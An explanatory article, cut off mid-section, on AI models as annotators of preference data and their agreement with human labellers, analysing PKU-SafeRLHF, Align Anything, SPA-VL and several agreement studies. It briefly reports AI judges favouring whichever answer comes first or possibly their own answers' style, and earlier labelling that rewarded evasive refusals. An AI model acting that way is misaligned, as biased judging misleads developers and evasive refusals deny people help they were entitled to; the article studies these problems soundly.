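# Human-AI joint annotation of preference data: multimodal models as annotators and their agreement with people

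## Preference data, and why AI models are asked to label it

Preference data are records of choices between answers. A developer collects prompts, gets two answers to each from one or more models, and asks someone which answer is better. The prompt, its two answers and the label form a *preference pair*, and developers use large sets of these pairs to train AI models to give answers that people like. Preference pairs for a *multimodal model*, which takes in or produces images, video or audio as well as text, also contain those media.

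In an invented example, the prompt is a photograph of a market stall with the question "What is the woman selling?" Answer A is "Oranges." Answer B is "She is selling oranges and lemons from a wooden cart under a striped awning, while a customer counts out coins." The picture shows the cart, the awning and the customer, but no lemons. A labeller who puts accuracy first picks A, while another who thinks one word is a poor reply and doesn't check for lemons picks B. Training treats whichever label enters the dataset as correct.

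### From pairs to a trained model

Developers commonly use the pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, ties the scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so the zero point can be set anywhere. *CropReward* (2026), a dataset of human choices between crops of a photograph, gives the uncropped original a score of zero and scores the crops relative to it.

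Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by lowering −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across all pairs. If ten people label the market-stall pair and seven pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is small because the vote was divided. If the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, training widens the gap as if all ten had agreed. The formula has no term for who did the labelling, so when the labels come from an AI model, r becomes an estimate of that model's preferences.

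*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual next steps. In reinforcement learning with an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. Some systems skip this further training. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the system generates several candidate plans and picks the one the reward model scores highest.

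### Why people disagree, and what their labels cost

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It includes matches that occur by chance, which chance-corrected measures discount. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare chatbot answers. Pairs of them agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% when ties were also counted.

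Some preference labels reflect taste. When the assigned labellers for *CropReward* disagree about which crop looks better, another person reviews the pair and the majority decides, but a majority vote on a matter of taste can only show which preference is more common.

The instructions given to annotators also affect the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, report that Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless of two responses, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. New instructions told workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and the measured difference in harmlessness between two kinds of model shrank considerably. The researchers attribute this to the wording, but they had also switched to a different supplier of workers, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

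Human annotators also get tired. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of models that help to detect anomalies, had five experts check the grades that GPT-5 had given to 370 answers. To limit fatigue, the experts were asked only to agree or disagree with each grade, instead of scoring the answers independently. They accepted 93.8% of the grades, but they could see GPT-5's grade and explanation, so the figure does not show how often they would have given the same grade on their own.

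Judging some pairs also requires facts that the labeller does not know. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, list knowledge among the limits on human preference data, along with time and money. A labeller comparing two answers on an unfamiliar technical point may well choose the one that sounds more convincing.

People agree less on preferences when the data include images, video or audio. In a check by Ji and colleagues, with ten annotators and 100 pairs per task, preference agreement was 73.2% on text alone and between 58.7% and 63.2% on seven tasks with other media. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement implies a p of about 0.84, and 60% implies about 0.72. When p is 0.84, a majority of three labellers finds the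 more popular answer about 93% of the time. When p is 0.72, it takes about nine labellers to do as well. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only indicative, but they suggest that a modest drop in agreement can mean paying for many more labels.

Each verdict also takes more work. *VA-Judger* (2026) assesses generated video with sound on visual quality, audio quality, faithfulness to the prompt and the fit between sound and picture. The speech dataset *UniSRM* (2026) requires its human checkers to wear headphones, sit somewhere quiet and pass a qualifying test. For *OSReward* (2026), three annotators judged each recording of an AI agent operating a computer, replaying it step by step and writing down their reasons. Annotation, review and a recheck of the hard cases took roughly 800 hours of human work.

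The number of comparisons adds to the bill. Fifteen versions of one photograph make 105 possible pairs, and *CropReward* had 106,995 pairs to label.

An AI model's verdict costs almost nothing by comparison. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model that accepts images, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. A token is a word fragment or a comparable piece of an image. If the model reads 2,000 tokens and generates 1,000 for each pair, judging 100,000 pairs costs about $70. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need almost 1,700 hours to judge them all once.

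### How AI models came to give labels

Preference labels that come from an AI model instead of a person are called AI feedback, and their use in training chat assistants dates from *Constitutional AI*. Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they showed the model the conversation, both responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and had it choose between the responses in a multiple-choice format. They used the model's probabilities for the two options as the label, such as 70/30, which worked much better than labeling one response the outright winner.

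Their reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human ones. The two sources were mixed from the start, but people and the model labelled different pairs, divided by subject. The team wanted to reduce cost and to be able to change the training objective without collecting new human labels each time. They warned that the method automates decisions further and could obscure them.

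In 2023 Zheng and colleagues studied a related use, the grading of finished chatbots, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge". An *AI judge* is any model asked to compare or score answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 85% of votes when ties were excluded, compared with 81% agreement between people. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. The researchers also found that AI judges had biases, such as preferring whichever answer came first.

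An AI judge becomes an *AI annotator* when its verdicts are used to build a dataset, either as labels or as advice to human annotators. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score 255,864 answers on four aspects of quality and built 340,025 preference pairs from the scores, more than any human dataset in their comparison contained.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, then tested eleven multimodal models as judges, including GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. The models came closest to human judgement when they chose between two answers, and did worse at scoring single answers or ranking several. When scoring, for instance, Google's Gemini gave most answers about 4 out of 5. The result for pairs was encouraging for preference labelling, which only requires choosing between two answers, but the human judgements came from six of the paper's own authors.

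Researchers still argue about the quality of such labels. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) criticizes human annotation as slow, costly and inconsistent. It also criticizes several AI-labelled multimodal datasets for relying on a closed model's judgments without any reference answer to check them against. Automatic rules that check the final answer miss errors in the reasoning before it.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without preference labels from anyone. The model learns to score a caption from the web above a deliberately altered copy. A weakness of this approach is that two versions trained on separate halves of the same data tied on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations (invented content).

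### GPT-4o and the judges of 2026

Many multimodal labels of the past two years come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced on 13 May 2024. It uses one neural network for text, images and sound, whereas earlier voice features chained three models and lost tone of voice and background noise. At launch, the API, the interface through which programs use the model, offered only text and vision. OpenAI lists the standard version as taking text and images as input and producing text as output, so researchers who use it to judge a video must send it still frames.

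OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), but let business and education customers keep using it inside custom GPTs until 3 April. The model still worked in the API in November 2026, but OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna instead. After that date, people outside OpenAI will generally be unable to rerun a GPT-4o labelling process, though its labels will remain in the datasets.

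The judges in 2026 studies are mostly newer general-purpose models, many of which read images. *ChartAnno* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to assess annotated charts. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) chose Gemini 3.1 Pro after comparing four models with human raters. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) began with GPT-5.4 and repeated the check with GPT-5.5 after its release. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the comparison to judges of audio and video.

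A hosted judge can also change while its name stays the same. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded the models' image understanding and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. Image labels the models produced before the fix therefore came from weaker annotators than labels they produced after it.

### Four roles for an AI annotator

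*Joint annotation* is a labelling process in which people and AI annotators both shape the final labels. How they do so depends on the role the designers give the model.

An *adviser* proposes a label, and a person sees it before making the final decision. Zheng and colleagues tried something close to this by showing raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It might equally show deference, since nobody tested how often raters would yield to another person's opinion, or to a wrong one.

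A *fellow rater* judges the same items as people do, but they do not see its verdict. In *CropReward*, five multimodal models each vote for one crop, the other, or "equivalent", and how far they agree determines how many people assess the pair. People give all the final labels, but the models still have some influence. If pairs the models agree on go to fewer people, as one would expect, then an error that all five make gets less human scrutiny than one that only some make.

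An *inspector* checks existing labels and passes doubtful ones to people. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) does this with descriptions of video clips, not preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote the labels, three model-based checks examined each of 330,000 clips, and the 18.6% without a unanimous verdict went to human annotators. The process left 98.8% of the labels unchanged, including any mistakes that all three checks missed.

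A *bulk labeller* produces most or all of the labels, and people check at most a portion of them. In *UniSRM*, Gemini labelled the speech pairs, then people checked the test set and one of the training sets, keeping only the pairs where Gemini's label matched the human majority. This kind of filter removes many bad labels, but it also removes every pair on which Gemini and people truly disagree, so the resulting test set cannot be used to find where Gemini's preferences differ from human ones.

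Other models, instead of people, can check a model's labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had three other models re-annotate all 2,400 responses that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had labelled. Of the resulting preference pairs, 91.7% kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. The labels therefore depend little on which of the four models gave them, but this check would not catch a misreading of the law that all four share.

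## Two documented pipelines: PKU-SafeRLHF and Align Anything

An AI model can hold several of these roles in one project. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 advise the annotators and later inspect their work. Their dataset contains only text, but it inspired the joint annotation in *Align Anything*, which also covers images, video and audio. A group at Peking University built both datasets and BeaverTails, the older dataset with which they compare PKU-SafeRLHF. Jiaming Ji is a lead author of all three papers, so it is safest to tell them apart by dataset name.

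### GPT-4 as adviser and inspector

PKU-SafeRLHF has about 265,000 question-and-answer items. Many of the questions ask for something harmful, such as how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Annotators first judge each answer by itself. They mark it safe or unsafe, and if it is unsafe they choose from 19 harm categories and three severity levels. They then compare two answers to the same question, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the bribery example, one answer recommends using an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators preferred the second answer on both counts. The two judgments can also favor different answers. Of two answers about breaking into a government database, annotators found the first more helpful and the second less harmful.

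Ji and colleagues brought in GPT-4 because the group's earlier annotators had been inconsistent even after extensive training. GPT-4 suggests labels for each question and answer and writes an analysis, and annotators use both to "refine their judgments". The phrase might mean that annotators form a judgment before seeing the suggestion, but the researchers describe no step that records it.

The appendix has two sets of instructions for GPT-4, one for identifying harm categories and one for rating severity. Both cover a single answer at a time, so neither has GPT-4 choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 can still affect the preference labels, because annotators see the safety labels from the first stage and further comments from GPT-4 when they compare answers. If one answer is labeled safe and the other unsafe, the harmlessness choice is almost settled. A wrong suggestion that an annotator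 accepts in the first stage can therefore decide a preference label in the second.

Three layers of inspection follow. In a batch of 10,000 items, GPT-4 inspects 20%, and the batch goes back to the annotators if fewer than 80% of those pass. A human quality team then samples 10% and requires at least 85% to pass. Finally, the researchers check 5 to 10% and expect more than 85% to match their standards. If each layer draws its sample independently, between 6,480 and 6,840 items enter the dataset without any inspection, and between 8,100 and 8,550 without inspection by a person. The original annotator, who had GPT-4's suggestion on the screen, is therefore the only person who checks most items.

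The pass marks also allow a fair number of disputed labels. A batch of 10,000 can pass with 400 disputes in GPT-4's sample and 150 in the quality team's. Luck also affects whether small batches pass. Ji and colleagues give no batch size, but in a batch of 500, the quality team would check 50 items, and a batch with only 80% good labels would still pass that check about one time in five.

The group made GPT-4 an inspector because human inspection had been the main bottleneck in making BeaverTails, and every new inspector had needed frequent contact with the researchers. But GPT-4 now checks labels that its own suggestions helped to produce. An annotator who copied every suggestion would presumably pass the first inspection. One who corrected GPT-4 on a quarter of the items would score about 75% and have to redo the batch, even if every correction were right. The human inspectors can't prevent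 this because they only see batches that GPT-4 has already passed.

### How often GPT-4 and the human roles agreed

Ji and colleagues report raw agreement between GPT-4 and four groups of people, and between those groups:

| | Crowdworkers | Quality team | Project manager | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 86.2% |
| Crowdworkers | | 85.1% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Quality team | | | 86.1% | 85.6% |
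| Project manager | | | | 88.2% |

GPT-4 agrees with people almost as often as they agree with one another. On average, it agrees with a human role 84.1% of the time, while two human roles agree 85.6% of the time. GPT-4 agrees with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers do, possibly because it works from instructions that the researchers presumably wrote and applies them the same way to every item.

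The lowest agreement rate in the table is 82.3%, between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers, who read its suggestions as part of their job. The rate would be close to 100% if they simply copied the suggestions, so this is mild evidence against wholesale copying. It does not show how often a suggestion changed a crowdworker's choice, because nobody reports what the crowdworkers would have chosen without one.

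Ji and colleagues do not specify which label the table covers, and the meaning of the numbers depends heavily on the label. If it is safe or unsafe and each occurs half the time, two raters who guessed would agree on 50% of items, and 82.3% agreement would equal a chance-corrected value of about 0.65. If the raters had to name the same harm categories out of 19, 82.3% would be a much stronger result. They also do not give the number of items. Each figure would have a margin of error of about five points with 200 items, nearly as wide as the range in the table, and about one point with 5,000.

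The pass marks may also have affected the agreement figures. Agreement between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers is just above the 80% a batch needs to pass GPT-4's inspection, and agreement between the quality team and the crowdworkers is just above the 85% needed to pass the team's. If the table covers only accepted batches, the inspection process guarantees much of this agreement. But agreement between the researchers and the crowdworkers is 83.8%, which is below the pass mark for the final check, so the table may include rejected batches or measure a different label.

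The table also allows a rough test of whether the inspections would catch labels copied from GPT-4. If the table does cover the inspected labels, a batch copied entirely from GPT-4 would on average narrowly miss the quality team's mark (84.1% against 85%) and pass the researchers' check (86.2%). Because of sampling variation, some copied batches would pass both checks.

### Did joint annotation make the labels more consistent?

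Ji and colleagues claim that joint annotation made PKU-SafeRLHF more consistent than BeaverTails, an older dataset annotated without AI suggestions. Crowdworkers labeled 99,734 different question-and-answer items for *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), with an average of 3.34 people per item. They agreed with one another on 81.68% of safety labels, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences.

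PKU-SafeRLHF has no published figure for agreement between two crowdworkers, so it can't be compared directly with BeaverTails. The nearest substitute is the crowdworkers' agreement with the three other human roles, which ranges from 83.8% to 85.1%. If those figures refer to safety labels, the improvement over BeaverTails is two to three and a half points, and joint annotation made little difference at best. If they refer to preferences, the improvement is more than 20 points, and joint annotation might have changed the data substantially.

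Even a clear improvement could have several causes, because the group changed much besides GPT-4's role. The new answers had 32% less garbled or unclear text than those in BeaverTails. The number of annotators fell from 70 to 28, and the group had learned from the first project.

The annotators could also press a button to withdraw unsuitable items. Their handbook lists highly subjective comparisons, questions beyond the annotator's knowledge and nearly identical answers as impossible to label. People disagree most on pairs like these, so withdrawing them raises agreement on the pairs that remain. BeaverTails annotators could mark a comparison as very uncertain, but they were still instructed to give their best judgement when two answers were hard to tell apart.

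BeaverTails shows how much agreement can improve without AI suggestions. For the first two weeks, its researchers rejected every batch of annotations. Annotators were judging each answer's safety and ranking it in a single pass, and they disagreed with the researchers about questions such as whether a factual error makes an answer harmful. The researchers then split the work into two stages and replaced the broad question of harm with a separate question for each of 14 harm categories. These changes raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. These figures measure how well annotators matched the researchers, so they aren't directly comparable with agreement between crowdworkers. Still, they show that better instructions and practice can produce gains as large as any the group attributes to GPT-4.

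Suggested labels could also raise agreement without making any label more accurate. Suppose that GPT-4 and annotators working alone are each right 90% of the time, and that all their mistakes are independent. Two annotators then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), close to the BeaverTails figure for safety. If each annotator instead copies GPT-4's label on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 86.5% because both sometimes copy the label for the same item, but each is still right only 90% of the time. The pull of a suggested label on the person who sees it is called anchoring, and a consistency figure alone does not show whether agreement rose because of anchoring or better judgement.

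As further evidence of their data's quality, Ji and colleagues trained the same starting models on each dataset. The versions trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won 81 to 90% of comparisons on helpfulness and 87 to 92% on harmlessness. This suggests that the newer dataset is better for training, but it does not show that GPT-4's advice made it better, because the questions, the answers and the selection of items also changed.

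A fair test of the claim would give the same items to two randomly chosen groups of annotators, show GPT-4's suggestions to only one group, and compare both groups' labels with carefully verified ones. Ji and colleagues report no such trial.

### Align Anything and its written feedback

Ji and colleagues designed *Align Anything* for models that take in or produce any mixture of text, images, video and audio. They collected answers from 27 models for eight kinds of task and had 45 annotators. GPT-4o helped annotate the text and images, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro helped annotate the video and audio. The researchers chose these two models because they considered them the best multimodal annotators then available.

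Each answer receives scores from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, with a written reason. The three dimensions that apply to every task are how well the answer follows the prompt, whether it obeys logical and physical rules, and how much information it gives. Others depend on the medium. Generated video, for example, gets separate scores for smooth transitions between frames, a coherent story and natural movement. The separate scores show why one answer was preferred, while a plain preference label records only which answer won. In the market-stall example, an annotator could give the answer "Oranges." a low score for information and a high one for following the prompt.

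People and models also write feedback on each answer, consisting of a critique of its strengths and weaknesses and suggestions for improvement. Ji and colleagues describe this as a combination of insights from GPT-4o and human annotators, but they don't explain how they resolve disagreements between them or whether the annotators see GPT-4o's scores before giving their own.

GPT-4o was also one of the models that answered the image questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of those that answered the video and audio questions. Each AI annotator could therefore be comparing its own answer with another model's. If a model favours its own style, that preference can enter the dataset through both its scores and its written feedback. Human annotators might correct it, but readers can't tell from the published description how often they did.

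In their check with ten annotators, the researchers measured agreement both with and without this feedback:

| Task | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text questions, text answers | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Questions about images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Generated images | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Mixed text and images, in and out | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Questions about video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Generated video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
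| Questions about audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Generated audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

The low agreement figures look stronger than they are because some agreement happens by chance. If A and B each win half the time, the 58.7% for generated audio is only 8.7 points above chance. The chance-corrected agreement is about 0.17, compared with 0.46 for text.

Written feedback barely changes agreement on text but raises it by five to eight points everywhere else. If each person again picks the more popular answer independently and with the same probability, the increase on image questions corresponds to that probability rising from 0.75 to about 0.82. A majority of three people would then pick the more popular answer about 91% of the time instead of 84%.

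That calculation assumes independent judgements, though, and the feedback may have made them less independent. Ji and colleagues argue that feedback captures finer details of what people prefer. This is plausible if each annotator had to write a critique, since writing one forces a person to look closely at the picture or listen to the whole recording. But if the ten annotators read the same critique, they may have agreed more for that reason alone. When the shared critique comes from GPT-4o, some of the added agreement could be agreement with GPT-4o. The researchers don't describe the procedure in enough detail to tell which explanation is right. An experiment could test this by comparing annotators who write their own critiques with annotators who read one by another person or by a model.

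### What the agreement table leaves out

The table appears in a discussion of agreement between humans and AI, but its caption calls the figures human preference agreement. The figures cannot show how often GPT-4o picked the answer that people preferred, whether its participation improved the labels, or which of two disagreeing annotators was right.

In the appendix, Ji and colleagues describe a separate study of human-AI agreement. It used the same numbers of pairs and annotators and covered overall preference as well as the individual dimensions. They conclude that AI can partly replace human judgement and does well on some of the dimensions specific to one medium, but that its accuracy and its consistency with people fall when a task includes more than text. The results appear only in a chart without exact percentages, so readers can see the direction but can't calculate how far GPT-4o's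 agreement with people falls short of people's agreement with one another.

The main text gives one percentage for agreement between a model and people, and it is for a separate judge model. The researchers trained this judge on 5,000 human preferences about how well the text, images, video and sound in an answer fit together, and it agreed with human annotators 66.4% of the time. The judge did not label the main dataset, so the figure does not measure how well GPT-4o or Gemini agree with people.

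Training results provide some further evidence. Ji and colleagues used the written feedback to train a model that critiques answers. Another model then rewrites its own answer in response to the critique, and the original and the rewrite form a new preference pair, so the critic in effect supplies the label. They applied DPO first with ordinary pairs and then with these new ones. The new pairs gave better results in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though several gains were tiny. The largest gains were on questions about images, where one model scored 90.0 on a benchmark before training, 88.2 after training on ordinary pairs and 97.4 after training on the new pairs.

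These results suggest that the critiques contain useful information, whoever wrote them. Another test measured how often a model's rewritten answers beat its original ones. On image questions, the rewrites won 57.8% of comparisons when the trained critic supplied the feedback, and 44.8% when the model criticised its own answers. However, the judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also helped to annotate the training data. A critic that had learned their preferences could score better with them than with people.

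### SPA-VL: checking the model against itself

*SPA-VL* (2024), a dataset of safety preferences for models that read images, uses GPT-4V instead of people as the annotator. GPT-4V compares each pair of answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. The pair stays in the dataset only if GPT-4V picks the same answer both times.

This swap check targets AI judges' preference for the first answer. Suppose GPT-4V judges 100 pairs. On 60 it picks the better answer in either order, on 20 it always picks whichever answer comes first, and on 20 it picks the worse answer in either order, perhaps because that answer is longer. If it judged each pair once, in random order, about 70 of the 100 labels would be right. The swap check removes the 20 pairs decided by position, which raises accuracy to 75% (60 of 80). But the 20 consistent mistakes remain, and their share of the dataset grows from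 20% to 25%.

In the market-stall example, a judge that favors detail and overlooks the missing lemons would choose the longer answer in both orders, so the pair would pass the check with the wrong label. PKU-SafeRLHF at least involves a person in each label, although that person also sees GPT-4's annotation.

The swap check also tends to remove close calls, because the order of the answers is most likely to matter when a judge sees little difference between them. PKU-SafeRLHF's withdraw button has a similar effect for human annotators. Either filter can make a dataset cleaner, but agreement measured on the remaining pairs will overstate how often the same annotators would agree on unfiltered ones.

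### What a dataset paper can show about its own process

Dataset papers are the best source for what a team set out to do. For example, people outside the project know only from the PKU-SafeRLHF appendix that GPT-4 inspects labels it helped to produce. Such papers are much weaker evidence that a particular step worked, because the team usually ran the process only one way and measured the result afterwards.

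Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect during annotation. An annotation platform could save each person's first verdict before showing the model's suggestion. It could also count how often annotators overrule the model and how often inspectors later agree with the annotators in those cases. Reporting how many batches failed and how many pairs annotators withdrew would help readers interpret agreement on the rest. Neither PKU-SafeRLHF nor Align Anything reports these numbers.

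A controlled comparison within the project would take more work, but not much. To detect a rise in agreement from 82% to 85% by the usual statistical standards, a team would need two people to label each of about 4,800 items, half with suggestions and half without. That is less than 2% of the items in PKU-SafeRLHF. The team would also need verified labels for at least some of those items, because in the earlier example, when two annotators copied GPT-4 half the time, their agreement rose by 4.5 points but their accuracy did not improve.

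## How often AI annotators agree with people on text, images, video and audio

In an agreement study, people and a model judge the same items separately, and researchers count how often the verdicts match. Such studies can show how often a model gives the label that a person would have chosen without seeing the model's, which cannot be determined from the published accounts of PKU-SafeRLHF and Align Anything. The match rate means little on its own because people also disagree with one another, so researchers compare it with the *human ceiling*, the rate at which people agree with one another on the same items. A model can exceed this ceiling if its verdicts are closer to the typical person's than most individuals' verdicts are.

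### GPT-4 and three students

UltraFeedback, the text dataset labelled by GPT-4, came with an early study of how often GPT-4 agrees with people. Cui and colleagues drew 100 pairs of answers from their own dataset and 100 from each of three sets of test questions for chatbots. Three students labelled all 400 pairs as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie, so random guessing would give 33% agreement. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a student on 59.7% of pairs, and two students agreed with each other on 56.1%. The gap is too small to mean much, because the agreement rate between any two annotators has a margin of error of nearly five points.

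GPT-4 matched the majority vote of the three students on 68.6% of pairs, more often than it matched individual students. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones. But almost any sensible rater would match a majority vote more often than one person, because the vote cancels out some individual quirks. Each student matched the majority of the other two students and GPT-4 on 60 to 63% of pairs. GPT-4's higher rate suggests that it was a steadier judge than any one student, though the comparison is inexact because GPT-4 was measured against a majority made up only of students.

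Similar averages can also hide large disagreements. In a second analysis, the team's own chatbots won 64.3% of contests according to the students and 67.3% according to GPT-4. But the students picked the team's chatbot as the winner 11 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did on one set of questions and 15 points less often on another, and these differences offset each other in the averages.

The students and GPT-4 also disagreed about coding, maths and logic questions, where GPT-4 gave fewer ties and more losses. Cui and colleagues had another expert work out which answers were correct, and the resulting wins, ties and losses were close to the students' figures, so the students seem to have been more accurate than GPT-4 here. The sample may have been very small, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 19 questions.

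### Pairs, scores and rankings for images

For *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen and colleagues collected about 4,400 questions about images from 14 existing datasets and about 17,000 answers from six models. GPT-4V came closest to the human labels overall. When it compared two answers, it agreed with the human labels 63.6% of the time counting ties and 77.3% without ties. When it scored single answers from 1 to 5, its scores had a 0.49 correlation with the human scores (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none). When it ranked several answers, the average distance from the human order was 0.36 (0 means identical orders).

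The models seem better at judging pairs than at scoring or ranking, but part of the difference comes from the units. If each of two answers wins half the time, 77.3% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55, not far above 0.49. By the same conversion, Gemini's 61.5% on pairs becomes 0.23, below the 0.30 it reached when scoring. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable even after the conversion, because a judge can also raise its correlation across many questions by noticing that some questions get worse answers than others.

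The researchers also report 79.3% "human agreement" with GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs, measured by showing annotators each verdict and asking whether they agreed with it. On the same ten datasets, GPT-4V matched labels that people had given independently 68.3% of the time, counting ties. Like RobustMAD's 93.8% for GPT-5, the 79.3% is an approval rate and should not be treated as an agreement rate.

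High agreement doesn't prove that a judge used the picture. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V compare the answers in a sample of 425 pairs without the image. Excluding ties, it matched the human labels 86.8% of the time, almost as often as when it had a detailed description of the image (87.8%). Counting ties, the figures were 49.1% and 54.4%. Without the image, GPT-4V gave a verdict on only 355 of the pairs. The 86.8% therefore probably comes from pairs in which a judge can spot the weaker answer from the text, for example because the answer rambles or contradicts itself. A judge could not detect the missing lemons in the market-stall example that way.

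GPT-4V's verdicts also varied when the researchers repeated the same request six times. It gave the same verdict in more than half the runs for only 67.5% of pairs, 61.1% of scores and 41.8% of rankings. Because GPT-4V is inconsistent, some of its disagreement with people is probably random variation that averaging several runs would reduce.

### Whole conversations

Most preference data cover one question and one answer, but people often exchange several messages with a chatbot. *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025; a different Chen, from the Peking University group behind Align Anything) covers conversations that mix text and images. The dataset has 52,600 conversations with about five images each. Crowdworkers rated individual turns on four dimensions, such as visual quality, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the style stays consistent.

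Several models, including GPT-4o, then rated the same material. They agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations. The researchers advise against replacing human annotators until AI feedback proves reliable.

Their more detailed benchmark supports the advice but shows a less consistent effect of length. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.24 for single turns and 0.15 for whole conversations. On visual quality, no model's correlation exceeded 0.13. In pairwise comparisons, the models' average accuracy was 50 to 54% for turns and 51 to 55% for conversations, where guessing would give 50% if the pairs contain no ties. Length made scoring worse, but it could hardly make the comparisons worse because the models were already close to chance on single turns.

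A model can agree with people on 60% of ratings and still be nearly useless at choosing between answers, possibly because both give mostly good marks. If a person and a model each call 70% of turns good, they will agree on 58% by chance alone (0.7² + 0.3²). Models in the study did tend to give whole conversations high scores.

The way answers were selected may also explain the poor results on pairs. For each turn, the system generated more than ten candidate answers and kept the best two to four. The remaining answers were similar in quality, and Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people least when two chatbots were closely matched. Developers also gain most from reliable labels in these close cases.

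### Emotion in video, and the effect of keeping only unanimous labels

*EMOPREFER* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on video with sound. Three master's students who study emotion watched clips, most showing one person facing the camera. For each clip, they chose the better of two written descriptions of the person's emotional state or declared a tie. Two students agreed on 69.3% of clips excluding ties and 59.2% including them.

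The researchers then kept only the clips on which all three students agreed, and tested 20 models on them. Without ties, the best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, chose the same description as the students 67.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 59.4% of the time. Lian and colleagues treat the 69.3% agreement between students as the upper bound and note that even the best model falls short.

The two-point gap between the best model and human level is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures cover different clips. The students' figure evidently includes the clips on which they disagreed, while the models' figures exclude them. Clips were kept only if the students agreed, so the students' agreement on those clips is 100%, and the best model falls about 33 points short of that.

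The filter also removed a large share of the clips. Pairs of annotators agreed 59.2% of the time, so all three annotators agreed on between 39% and 59% of the clips. The discarded clips were probably the ambiguous ones.

An invented example shows how this filter can raise a model's score. Suppose half of all pairs are easy and half are hard, and three people all agree on 86% of the easy pairs and 28% of the hard ones. Keeping only the unanimous pairs leaves a set that is about three-quarters easy. A model that matches the human label on 80% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones would score 67.5% before the filter and about 74% after it.

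Unanimous labels are more reliable, so the filter is a reasonable way to build a test set. But an AI annotator labeling a new dataset has to handle the hard pairs too, and it will probably agree with people less often on those than on the test pairs. The published figures are also slightly inflated because Lian and colleagues tried four ways of prompting each model and reported the one that worked best on the same clips.

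Qwen2-Audio, which processes only a clip's sound, reached 63.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL, which processes only the visuals, reached 65.3%. Qwen2.5-Omni processes both and scored two to four points higher, but that lead is within the margin of error for several hundred clips. GPT-4o probably received only still frames, which may partly explain its low score.

### GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the choice of ceiling

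The AI judges in the image and video studies date from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* uses newer judges, but on a different task. An AI agent tried out shopping and banking websites, and a model turned the records of its visits into suggestions for improving the sites. Three PhD students and an AI judge then decided whether each of 43 suggestions was useful.

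The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

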